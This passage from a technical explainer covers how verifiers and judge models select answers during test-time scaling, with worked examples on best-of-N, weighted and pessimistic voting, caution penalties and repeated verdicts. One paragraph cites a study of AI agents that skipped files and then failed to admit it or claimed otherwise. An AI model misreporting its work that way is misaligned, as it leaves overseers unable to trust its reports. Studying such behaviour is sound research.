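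Most of these are unsound solutions rather than wrong answers, because the verifier had already matched each final answer to the key. Some may come from faults in the key. One problem in *Mining or Synthesis?* asks for two values, but its key gives only one. One accepted solution to that problem lapses into strings of unrelated words before ending with 2.414, a rounded form of the right value.

The DeepSeek judge rejected answers at about half the human rate, and the Qwen judge at about a quarter of it. Wang and colleagues also found that models struggled to spot flawed reasoning. They asked three models, including GPT-4o, to pick out the unsound solutions among 453 that people had already labelled, and none did well.

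A judge model can still show a trend, since both judges rejected more answers as the number of attempts rose. To estimate the share of unsound solutions, the developer needs human labels for some of the same answers. Suppose those labels show that the judge rejects 26% of the unsound solutions and none of the sound ones. If it rejects 12.6% of a large sample, the true share is about 12.6/0.26 = 48%. This correction is unreliable if the judge's detection rate changes with difficulty, so the human labels should cover every group of problems the developer wants to compare.

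### Weak and strong generators

The developer must measure the error rate again when the generator changes. In the earlier comparison, Vicuna-7B, the weaker model, had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o's wrong programs were more likely to pass.

Iyengar reused Stroebl and colleagues' programs and tests for two benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Across 17 models on HumanEval+, the rank correlation between a model's single-sample accuracy and its rate of wrong programs that pass was 0.97, where 1 means an identical ordering. Across 10 models on MBPP+, it was 0.95. He also ran 80,403 programs from three generators on CodeContests, using the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as the truth. The generators ranked in the same order on both measures.

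The earlier comparison applied his HumanEval+ rates to invented accuracies of 10% and 85%. The table adds a weak model that is right 25% of the time. Each model writes 10,000 programs, and the tests accept every correct one.

| | Weak model, 10% correct | Weak model, 25% correct | Strong model, 85% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 1,000 | 2,500 | 8,500 |
| Wrong programs | 9,000 | 7,500 | 1,500 |
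| Wrong programs that pass | 135 | 113 | 465 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 1.5% | 1.5% | 31% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 11.9% | 4.3% | 5.2% |

The strong model's passing programs are more reliable than those of the weak model with 10% accuracy, but less reliable than those of the weak model with 25% accuracy. The odds that a passing program is wrong equal (1 − p)/p × f/τ, so the strong model's passing programs are more reliable only if its lower (1 − p)/p more than offsets its higher f. The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither implies the other.

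Iyengar describes his result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, which adds to the confusion. Their abstract mentions a "strong correlation" between accuracy and the false positive rate without giving its direction. The body of the paper shows that their rate falls as accuracy rises.

The reason a strong model's wrong programs pass more often is less clear. They may be nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs, while a weak model's wrong programs often fail the simplest test. The rates also cover different tasks for each model. A strong model makes few mistakes on easy tasks, so its wrong programs come mainly from tasks it finds hard, where the original tests might be poorer. Comparing the models only on tasks where both wrote wrong programs would help separate these explanations.

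For verifiers that return a score, Iyengar has a more specific explanation. He used 19 reward models to compare the wrong answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to MATH-500 problems. With one fixed threshold per reward model, the larger generator's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. He then set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. The larger generator's wrong answers then passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

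He concludes that a stronger generator shifts the scores of both correct and wrong answers upwards. Suppose scores have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the weaker generator's correct answers average 1 and its wrong ones 0. A threshold of −0.28 accepts 90% of the correct answers and 61% of the wrong ones. If the stronger generator's answers all score half a point higher, the same threshold accepts 96% of the correct answers and 78% of the wrong ones. Raising the threshold by half a point restores the original rates.

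The shift affects any system that accepts answers above a fixed score, but not best-of-N, which depends only on the order of the scores. Tests that only pass or fail a program have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger generator would need better tests to bring f back down.

### How far to trust an audit

An audit that uses extended tests as its stronger check undercounts wrong answers when those tests miss bugs and overcounts them when the tests reject correct programs. The overcount is largest for the best generators. Suppose the extended tests wrongly reject 3% of correct programs, and 5% of truly wrong programs pass the original tests whichever model wrote them. Each model writes 1,000 programs.

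| | Weak model, 10% correct | Strong model, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong programs that pass the original tests | 45 | 5 |
| Correct programs that the extended tests reject | 3 | 27 |
| Measured share of wrong programs that pass | 5.3% | 25.2% |
| True share of wrong programs that pass | 5% | 5% |
| Measured share of passing programs that are wrong | 33.1% | 3.5% |
| True share of passing programs that are wrong | 31.0% | 0.6% |

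Errors in the extended tests alone make the strong model's wrong programs seem five times as likely to pass. Such errors might explain some of the rise Iyengar measured, since HumanEval tasks are often ambiguous about unusual inputs, as Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge. Reading a sample of the strong model's supposed false positives would show how many are correct programs.

Human graders cause the same difficulty when errors are rare. Suppose that 2% of the submitted solutions are unsound, and that a grader misses 10% of those and wrongly fails 3% of the sound ones. The grader then fails 4.7% of the solutions, and most of those are sound. If 49% are unsound, the same grader fails 46%, which is close to the true rate. Taking the majority verdict of three independent graders would cut the share of sound solutions wrongly failed from 3% to about 0.3%, though graders who follow the same instructions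 may make the same mistakes. *Mining or Synthesis?* used only one grader per answer in its audit, so its data can't show how often graders would have disagreed. Careless errors alone are unlikely to explain its high rates, but a stricter or more lenient grader could have moved all of them.

Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If graders check n answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. To show that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, they must check about 300 answers without finding an error, and to show less than 0.1%, about 3,000. At N = 1,000, the generator must write and the verifier must score 300,000 candidates to produce 300 submitted answers for an audit. Checking 300 randomly chosen candidates would take far less computation, but the sample would include hardly any of the high-scoring answers that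 a search of that size submits.

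## Selection rules that do not trust the single highest score

Best-of-N fails whenever one wrong answer outscores every correct one. Voting rules reduce this risk by requiring several solutions to agree, and pessimistic rules do so by favoring answers that resemble the generator's usual output.

### Voting among the top-scored answers

Cobbe and colleagues tried a small change to best-of-N. The verifier still ranks the samples, but the system then takes a majority vote over the final answers of the top few. With 100 samples per problem, accuracy was highest when the vote included only the top 3 to 5. With 3,200 samples, the most they tried, it was highest with roughly the top 30. The best share of samples to include therefore fell from 3–5% to about 1%. They compared these options on the test problems, so the numbers are a rough guide.

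The table shows the five highest-scored answers to two invented problems. The correct answer is 36 on problem A and 12 on problem B.

| Rank by score | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 12 |
| 2 | 36 | 14 |
| 3 | 36 | 14 |
| 4 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 36 | 14 |

On problem A, best-of-N submits 48, which is wrong. A vote among the top five solutions submits the correct answer, 36, because the three correct solutions agree and the two wrong ones give different answers. On problem B, best-of-N is right, but the vote submits 14, which is wrong, because the generator makes the same mistake repeatedly and the verifier doesn't detect it.

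The three-bin example shows why the number of votes has to grow with the number of samples. Best-of-400 is right only 37% of the time because the top bin is unreliable. But 400 samples include only one top-bin candidate on average, so most of the five highest-scored answers still come from the middle bin, where two-thirds are correct. A top-five vote is right 63% of the time if all the wrong answers agree with one another, and about 91% of the time if no two of them do. With 4,000 samples, about ten candidates land in the top bin, and they usually fill all five places. If all the wrong answers agree, the top-five vote is then right only 6% of the time, whereas a vote among the top 50 is right about 85% of the time.

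### Voting weighted by score

A vote can also include every sample and use the scores as weights. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested two rules of this kind with a discriminative verifier, which reads a solution once and outputs a number without writing out any reasoning. Both rules group the solutions by final answer:

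- Weighted voting adds up the scores in each group and submits the answer with the largest total.
- Pessimistic verification takes the average score in each group and subtracts a penalty of α × ln N / (n + 1), where n is the number of solutions in the group. It submits the answer with the highest result.

The constant α sets the size of the penalty. At α = 0 the rule uses only the average score, and as α grows it approaches a plain majority vote.

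Suppose 32 solutions include the three groups below and three stray answers with low scores. With α = 0.5, the rules disagree.

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 18 | 0.40 | 7.20 | 0.31 |
| B (correct) | 10 | 0.70 | 7.00 | 0.54 |
| C (wrong) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

Best-of-N submits C, majority voting submits A, weighted voting also submits A by a small margin, and pessimistic verification submits B. But if C were correct, every rule except best-of-N would miss it. If scores run from 0 to 1, an answer that appears in only one of 32 solutions can score at most 0.13 after the penalty, so a rare correct answer has little chance however highly the verifier rates it.

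Weighted voting also requires scores that are never negative, because a solution with a negative score would lower its answer's total. Many reward models output negative numbers, so their scores need rescaling first.

Montgomery and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using ten models' answers to mathematics problems. The generator was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which reasons at length before writing a solution. The verifier saw only the written solution, because including the preceding reasoning made every selection rule less accurate. The table gives the accuracy in percent with 32 samples per problem. LiveBench Math is a collection of recent mathematics questions.

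| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On AIME, best-of-32 did worse than a majority vote that ignored the verifier, but adding the same verifier's scores to the vote improved it. The scores were informative about most answers, but the single highest score was unreliable. As the number of samples rose to 128, best-of-N soon levelled off and in places declined, while both rules that combined votes with scores kept improving.

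The gains over majority voting are small, between 0.5 and 2.5 points. Each year's AIME set has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. The paper's 95% intervals are at most ±0.6 points, but they come from redrawing subsets of one fixed pool of samples, so they don't account for how results would vary with a different pool or different problems. The gains appear on all four sets, which is better evidence than any single figure. The GPQA result is some further evidence because its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, while the verifier was trained only on mathematics.

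The gains also took little extra computation. Scoring 32 solutions used 2% as much computation as writing them and took 1.7 seconds on one GPU, compared with about 24 minutes to write them. Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5 after trying several values on held-out problems. Heimdall, a stronger verifier that writes out its reasoning, uses 0.1, since a more reliable verifier justifies a smaller penalty.

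Weighted voting doesn't remove the plateau, as Brown and colleagues found with ArmoRM's scores. If the generator's most frequent answer is wrong and the verifier rates it about as highly as the correct one, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to select the wrong answer.

### Answers that a program cannot compare

Like plain majority voting, all these voting rules need answers that software can match. Even with numbers, the software has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Two correct proofs of a theorem, or two correct programs for the same task, will almost never match word for word.

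The voting rules don't help if every solution is in its own group. Each group's total is one solution's score and the penalty for small groups is the same for all, so weighted voting and pessimistic verification both submit the highest-scored solution, as best-of-N does. A top-five vote becomes a five-way tie.

A developer could group programs by running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Somebody has to write or generate those inputs, and programs that agree on them may still differ on others. Proofs have no obvious equivalent. Two proofs can share most of their steps and differ in a step that is wrong in one of them. Montgomery and colleagues tested only questions with short answers, so their results provide little evidence about proofs or code.

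### Pessimism over the whole distribution

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proposed a selection rule that needs only a score for each answer. They measure a verifier's quality by its average squared error over the answers the generator typically writes. A verifier can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare answers, which hardly affect the average. Wide searches find these rare answers, and Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss for best-of-N grows, in the worst case, with the square root of N.

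Their rule limits how much more likely than before any answer can become. It has two settings, the number of samples N and a caution level β:

1. Sample N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the average of max(0, score − c) over those answers equals β.
3. Go through N samples one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − c) / (R − c), where R is the highest possible score, and never accept one that scores below c.
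4. Submit the first accepted answer. If the rule accepts none, submit one more sample without checking it.

The chance of submitting a given answer is then roughly the generator's probability of writing it, multiplied by (score − c)/β. This is a form of rejection sampling with partly random acceptance. A higher score raises an answer's chances in proportion, whereas best-of-N always submits the highest-scored answer. Soft best-of-N also chooses randomly with a preference for high scores, but its choice still shifts towards the top scores as the number of candidates, N, grows.

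Suppose the three bins in the earlier example have scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows where the submitted answer comes from when N is large.

| β | Cutoff | Top bin | Middle bin | Bottom bin | Selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.118 | 0.6% | 55.1% | 44.4% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 0.471 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0% | 66% |
| 0.001 | 0.798 | 50.4% | 49.6% | 0% | 43% |

With β = 0.1, the rule is right 66% of the time whether the user allows a thousand samples or a million, whereas best-of-N peaks at 64.7% with 14 samples and falls to 23.8% with 1,000. The rule accepts an answer after about five samples on average, not counting those used to set the cutoff. But if β is too large, the rule submits many low-scored answers, and if β is too small, the rule behaves like a wide best-of-N search.

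The guarantee concerns the shortfall, meaning how far the expected quality of the submitted answer falls below that of an ideal method. Once N is large enough, the shortfall is at most a constant times

√(C · ε²) + β · C + ε²/β

where ε² is the verifier's average squared error and C measures how much likelier the ideal method makes its answers than the generator does. N doesn't appear, so a larger search cannot push the shortfall above this limit. Huang and colleagues call the property scaling-monotonic, but it doesn't mean that accuracy never falls. They note that accuracy can decline with N if it starts above the guaranteed level. It cannot drop below that level.

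The guarantee can be weak on hard problems. If answers are right or wrong and the ideal method always submits a correct one, C is 1/p, and with the best β the limit is proportional to ε/√p. For a problem with p = 10% and a typical scoring error of ε = 0.2, ε/√p is 0.63, so even before multiplying by the constant, the guarantee allows accuracy to be 63 points short of perfect. No method that uses only samples, their probabilities and their scores can have a much better worst-case guarantee. Users also rarely know C and ε, which they need to set the best β.

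Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 answers to each question and compared the pessimistic rule, at its best β, with best-of-8,192. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, to generate answers and tested four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and the mathematics and chemistry questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The pessimistic rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, but the margins of error overlapped in all except one. The exception was GSM8K with the OASST reward model, where best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single sample and the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%.

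The comparison favors the pessimistic rule because it uses the best β for that rule but a very large N for best-of-N, where any decline is most severe. Huang and colleagues point out that, in theory, the rule should differ little from a well-tuned best-of-N when answers are simply right or wrong. They expect a larger advantage on tasks with finer measures of quality, such as whether a proof is sound, but did not test any such tasks.

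Yu and colleagues call the rule overly conservative because it limits every departure from the generator's usual answers equally, whether or not the verifier is likely to be wrong about them. In the example, suppose the top bin were perfectly reliable. Best-of-1,000 would then find and submit one of its correct answers 92% of the time. With β = 0.1, the pessimistic rule would still submit one only 1.3% of the time, because it uses the scores but not the precision at each score. A smaller β would help here, but only by removing the rule's protection against verifier errors. Yu and colleagues add that the rule struggles to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most generators and reward models. Adam Block is an author of both papers, so the criticism comes partly from a researcher who helped develop the rule.

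### Caution: a penalty for each unfamiliar answer

Yu and colleagues' own method, which they call caution, subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score. It reverses an idea from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which a program earns a reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly. Caution instead treats bad prediction as a sign that the reward model's score may be unreliable. The preparation happens once:

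1. Have the generator answer questions from the benchmark's training set. Nobody needs to label the answers.
2. Run each answer through the first ten layers of the reward model and record the resulting list of numbers, its internal representation of the text.
3. Train a second, lighter network, the predictor, to produce the same numbers from the same text.

For a new answer, the uncertainty α is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the reward model's actual representation. (This α has nothing to do with the penalty constant in pessimistic verification.) The distance should be small for text like the predictor's training examples and large for unusual text. The system then submits the answer with the highest value of

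r − λα

where r is the reward model's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Maximin search also subtracts an uncertainty penalty, but it applies one to sets of partial solutions.

Yu and colleagues put r and α on a common scale with an average of zero, so unusually familiar answers have a negative α and get a bonus. In the laundry example, the penalty moved the wrong solution from first of 1,000 to 996th. The short, correct solution to the other question rose from 976th to first.

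They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and used the same generator and OASST reward model as their best-of-N baseline. The table gives the accuracy in percent at N = 512, with the highest accuracy at any N in brackets.

| Dataset | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
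| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

Cautious selection reduced the decline in accuracy on all three datasets but did not eliminate it. On GSM8K, it kept most of the benefit of searching and beat best-of-512 by almost ten points. Yu and colleagues say accuracy improves steadily with N, but their figures show a fall from 82.6% to 81.1%. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined score still fell 7.5 points from its peak.

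The penalty alone did better than the combined score on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, where the best weight for the reward model's score was zero. On GSM8K, including the reward model's score helped slightly. Choosing the weight for a new kind of problem therefore requires some labelled answers to problems of that kind, although training the predictor requires no labels.

The result also leaves unclear what the penalty detects. Used alone, it has no information about correctness and selects the answer that looks most like the generator's usual GSM8K answers, yet it still beat random choice on BIG-Bench Hard. The penalty alone reached 22.1% there, while a single sample could have been at most 17.3% accurate, because all the methods are identical at N = 1 and the reward model peaked at 17.3%. On MATH-500, the penalty alone reached 11.9%, against at most 11.5% for a single sample, a difference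 that could be noise.

Formatting probably explains part of the gain. Yu and colleagues say that on easier problems most responses contain the right answer but some ignore the required format, and that the penalty filters those out. If formatting explains most of the gain, a few lines of code that discard badly formatted answers might work about as well. Running ordinary best-of-N after such a filter would test this, but Yu and colleagues don't report doing so. They also don't compare the penalty with majority voting, which favors typical answers too and needs no extra network. Their additional baselines on GSM8K were soft best-of-N, Best-of-Poisson and the rule by Huang and colleagues.

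### What the predictor has to learn

Caution depends on a predictor that predicts only familiar text well. Yu and colleagues found that a more powerful predictor didn't help. Predictors with the same structure as the reward model's layers matched its representations more closely than simplified ones did, but they gave 78.4–80.2% at the largest N, compared with 81.3–82.2% for the simplified ones. A powerful predictor also predicts unusual answers well, so its errors no longer identify them.

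The reward model's representations matter too. Yu and colleagues replaced them with the outputs of a randomly initialised network, the standard approach in curiosity research, and varied the penalty weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only).

| Penalty weight | Reward model's representations | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 72.5% | 71.3% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
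| 0.6 | 80.2% | 73.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

These are GSM8K accuracies at N = 512. Weights from 0.6 to 1 gave similar results, so the user doesn't need to tune the weight precisely on that dataset. The paper gives its default weight as 0.2 in the text of an appendix but 0.8 in the list of settings. The main GSM8K result, 81.1%, is close to the accuracy at 0.8 and far from the accuracy at 0.2.

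Yu and colleagues also prove that caution improves on best-of-N in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of Gaussian random numbers, and its true quality depends only on certain familiar features. The reward model is exactly right about those features and may be arbitrarily wrong about the others. Caution's advantage grows at least in proportion to √(log N). The proof assumes that an unfamiliar feature never makes an answer better. On a hard problem, the correct solution may use a method that the generator rarely tries, and the penalty would then lower its score.

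### The rules compared

The table leaves out the data needed to train the verifier itself, which every rule requires.

| Rule | Extra data | Extra computation | Kinds of answer | Largest N tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k voting | Labelled problems to choose k | Almost none | Short answers that a program can compare | 3,200 |
| Weighted voting | None | Almost none | Short answers that a program can compare | 128 (Montgomery and colleagues), 10,000 (Brown and colleagues) |
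| Pessimistic verification | Labelled problems to choose α | Almost none | Short answers that a program can compare | 128 |
| Pessimism over distributions | Labelled problems to choose β | Almost none | Any answer with a score | 8,192 |
| Caution | Unlabelled generator answers (at most 5,000 in the experiments), and labelled problems to choose λ | Training a predictor, then about as much again as scoring each answer | Any text, but tested only on questions with checkable answers | 512 |

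For questions with short answers, weighted voting is the easiest rule to try, since it reuses scores that best-of-N already needs and has nothing to tune. For proofs and code, the choice is between the two kinds of pessimism, though neither paper tested its method on proofs or code. Any rule that favors typical answers will do poorly where the generator is usually wrong, because the correct answer is then unusual.

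## Checking the same answer several times

A search selects a wrong answer when the verifier misjudges it. If the misjudgment is random, checking the answer again should usually catch it. A judge model writes different reasoning each time it evaluates an answer, so a system can collect several verdicts on the same answer and combine them.

Suppose each verdict accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time and a correct one 90% of the time, and all verdicts are independent. The table compares relying on a single verdict with requiring a majority of five, or all five, to accept.

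| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Precision, p = 10% | Precision, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10% | 90% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Majority of five | 0.86% | 99.1% | 92.8% | 53.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59.0% | 99.98% | 99.8% |

Taking the majority of five verdicts lowers both error rates. Requiring all five to accept rejects 41% of correct answers, but a system that can keep sampling makes up for this with about one and a half times as many attempts. When a system resamples until an answer is accepted, its accuracy can't exceed the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Requiring five independent acceptances would raise that limit to almost 100%, even on a problem that the generator solves once in a hundred tries.

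### Why verdicts repeat each other's mistakes

In practice, repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent, because the judge assesses the same text each time. If an error is persuasive, or concerns a subject that the judge handles badly, the judge will probably miss it every time.

A single judge's verdicts can be very consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had skipped some of their files admitted it, didn't mention it or claimed otherwise. The researchers collected eight verdicts on identical input for each of 774 cases, and all eight agreed in 705 (91%). If each verdict had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. The judge must therefore be either nearly always right or wrong in the same way each time, and repeating the test can't show which.

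Using several different judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judge models, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated judges, n / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21), gives the same figure. Its value stays below 4.8 for any n, so even a hundred judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes and choose the voting rule.

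### When a majority vote lowers precision

Iyengar models shared mistakes by giving each candidate answer its own probability, q, that a single verdict accepts it. Verdicts on the same candidate are independent given q. A wrong answer with an obvious slip might have q = 0.05, and a persuasive wrong answer might have q = 0.75.

A majority vote amplifies the judge's tendency to pass or fail a candidate. The persuasive wrong answer passes a single verdict 75% of the time, a majority of five 90% of the time, and a majority of very many verdicts almost always. A candidate with q below one half becomes less likely to pass as verdicts are added. If every q is exactly 0 or 1, repeating the check changes nothing.

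Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a majority of k verdicts accepts, where k is odd. The precision ceiling for a problem is then

p · T_k / (p · T_k + (1 − p) · F_k)

For a given p, this depends only on the ratio F_k / T_k. Iyengar's Proposition 2 follows: a majority of k verdicts lowers the ceiling, compared with a single verdict, exactly when

F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

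The vote lowers the ceiling only if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones, so a higher false positive rate alone isn't enough.

He gives two examples with p = 40%. In both, 60% of wrong answers have q = 0.75 and the other 40% have q = 0.05, so one verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers and a majority vote over very many verdicts accepts 60%. The examples differ only in the q values of their correct answers. The table shows the precision ceilings, and its five-verdict columns are calculated from the same assumptions.

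| Correct answers | One verdict | Majority of five | Majority of very many | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% always pass, 10% never do | 56.1% | 52.7% | 50.0% | 80.8% |
| Each passes 60% of verdicts | 46.0% | 45.8% | 52.6% | 26.7% |

In the first example, voting accepts more of the persuasive wrong answers but no more of the correct ones, so precision falls. In the second, with enough verdicts, voting accepts every correct answer, and this gain outweighs the additional wrong answers. Five verdicts are not enough, because they raise the acceptance rate for correct answers only from 60% to 68%.

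Unanimity is the best rule in the first example and the worst in the second. It works well if the judge consistently accepts correct answers but only sometimes accepts wrong ones. A user needs labelled answers to know in advance which case applies, because a run of accepting verdicts looks the same either way.

The proposition describes the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited samples. When samples are limited, checking each answer more times also changes how often the system accepts none of them.

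### Eight judges on mathematics and science questions

Iyengar tested the condition on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using public verdicts from eight judge models. Each call went to a randomly chosen judge. Iyengar compared the verdict from one call with the majority verdict from nine. The first two rows show acceptance pooled over all answers to a benchmark, and the rest are averages or shares over questions.

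| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers, nine calls vs one | × 1.05 (50.7% to 53.4%) | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers, nine calls vs one | × 1.03 (93.1% to 95.5%) | × 1.07 |
| Questions where nine calls changed the ceiling | Lowered it on 61% | Raised it on 86% |
| Average ceiling, one call and nine calls | About 72% for both | 56.9% and 63.8% |
| Change in selection accuracy | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 at N = 4, +3.3 at N = 16, +4.8 at N = 64 |

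On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, about twice the 15% expected if the judges made mistakes independently. A majority vote mostly confirms the mistakes that judges share, so the eight additional calls did not help. On GPQA, voting reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, so most of those answers must have fooled fewer than half of the judges.

The measured gain on GPQA at N = 64 was +4.8 points, still only about half of the +10.0 forecast from pooled error rates. That forecast used one pair of rates for all questions, but the judges' error rates varied with question difficulty. When Iyengar instead averaged over the measured verdicts on a separate set of questions, the forecast was +4.6.

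Each verdict also uses computation that could have produced another answer. With a judge call counted as one sample, always making nine calls per answer left accuracy 1.7 points below the best possible allocation on MATH-500 and 3.8 points below it on GPQA. Always making one call left accuracy 0.1 points below the best on MATH-500 and 2.6 points below on GPQA. Nine calls was therefore too many even on the benchmark where extra verdicts helped.

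### Heimdall: weighing verdicts against solutions

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, first trained a reasoning model to be a more accurate verifier, rewarding each correct verdict and penalising each wrong one. They left out problems whose sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, because those would teach the model to guess from a problem's difficulty instead of looking for errors.

Training raised the accuracy of Shi and Jin's verifier on solutions to AIME 2024 problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts raised it further, but it levelled off at about 97.5%. On AIME 2025, accuracy levelled off at 96.0%. The 2025 problems are a fairer test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the final version of the model. If each verdict had an independent 5.5% chance of error, a majority of five would be wrong about 0.15% of the time. With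 up to 64 verdicts, the error rate on the 2024 problems was still about 2.5%, which Shi and Jin attribute to biases that more verdicts can't remove.

Their selection algorithm is the original form of pessimistic verification, which Montgomery and colleagues later used with one score per solution. Here the judge gives M verdicts of 0 or 1 on each of N solutions, and an answer with n solutions behind it scores

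average verdict − α × ln(NM) / (nM + 1)

The penalty is largest for answers with few verdicts, whose averages are the least reliable.

Suppose the generator writes 64 solutions and α is 0.1, the value that Shi and Jin used. Twenty of the solutions give answer A, and the judge accepts them 85% of the time. Only one gives answer B.

| Verdicts per solution | Score of A | Verdicts accepting B | Score of B | Submitted |
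|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83 | 1 of 1 | 1.00 − 0.21 = 0.79 | A |
| 16 | 0.85 − 0.00 = 0.85 | 15 of 16 | 0.94 − 0.04 = 0.90 | B |

The rule accepts B with 16 verdicts but not with one, so it can submit a rare correct answer that voting would miss. But the penalty depends only on the product nM, so 16 verdicts on one solution count as much as one verdict on each of 16 solutions. If the judge makes the same mistake each time it reads B's solution, the extra verdicts make the rule more likely to accept a wrong answer.

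Shi and Jin tested pessimistic verification on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the generator. Single samples were right 54.2% of the time, and majority voting levelled off at 70%. With 256 solutions and 64 verdicts on each, or more than 16,000 verdicts per problem, pessimistic verification solved 25 problems (83.3%), and coverage was 28 problems (93.3%). The gain over voting is about four problems, so its exact size is uncertain.

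For four of the problems, only one of the 256 solutions was correct. The algorithm submitted it for one problem and missed it for the other three, which all needed spatial reasoning. The model that Heimdall was built from is weak at spatial reasoning, so the remaining failures seem to come from a lack of ability, which more verdicts from the same judge would probably not fix.

A simpler rule averages the verdicts on each solution separately and submits the solution with the highest average. It did worse than pessimistic verification when each solution had few verdicts. The gap narrowed with more verdicts but widened again with many solutions, because solutions with the same answer can differ in their reasoning, and grouping them averages over those differences. Shi and Jin expect the two rules to reach the same limit for proofs, which a program can't easily group.

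### How many verdicts a weak judge needs

A less accurate judge needs many verdicts before their average is useful. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) usually needed at least 32 verdicts per solution for good results. They compared two judges based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems, one trained on assessments written by GPT-4o and the other given only a prompt with two worked examples. The trained judge matched the prompted judge's accuracy with up to 16 times less computation, counting both solutions and verdicts, even though its verdicts could be twice as long. It also reached higher accuracy overall, so repeating the prompted judge's verdicts did not make up for their lower quality.

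### Requiring every verdict to agree

When the judge is inconsistent about a wrong answer, requiring a unanimous verdict is more likely to reject it than a majority vote. If the judge accepts the answer with probability 0.75 on each check, a majority of 16 verdicts will nearly always accept it, but all 16 will accept it only 1% of the time. Unanimity doesn't help if the judge always accepts the wrong answer.

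Several systems that check mathematical proofs reject a proof if any check finds an error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) runs its whole checking procedure k times. More runs can only reject more proofs, so the system accepts fewer wrong proofs and fewer correct ones as k grows. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), whose method shares a name with Heimdall's algorithm but works differently, checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and drops the proof as soon as one check finds an error. These three rounds take at most seven checks. Because the checks cover different stretches of text, they may be less likely to miss the same errors than seven readings of the whole proof.

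The most detailed evidence on unanimity comes from Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, which describes an NVIDIA system that took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 30 points out of 42, one above the threshold for a gold medal. It used three versions of the open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release, a version trained on examples of proofs and assessments (SFT), and a version trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs (RL). The search works in rounds:

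1. The three versions write 384 proofs of the problem.
2. The SFT and RL versions each give every proof eight verdicts. A verdict is 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with serious errors.
3. If all 16 verdicts on a proof are 1, the system accepts it, and the search for that problem ends with the current round.
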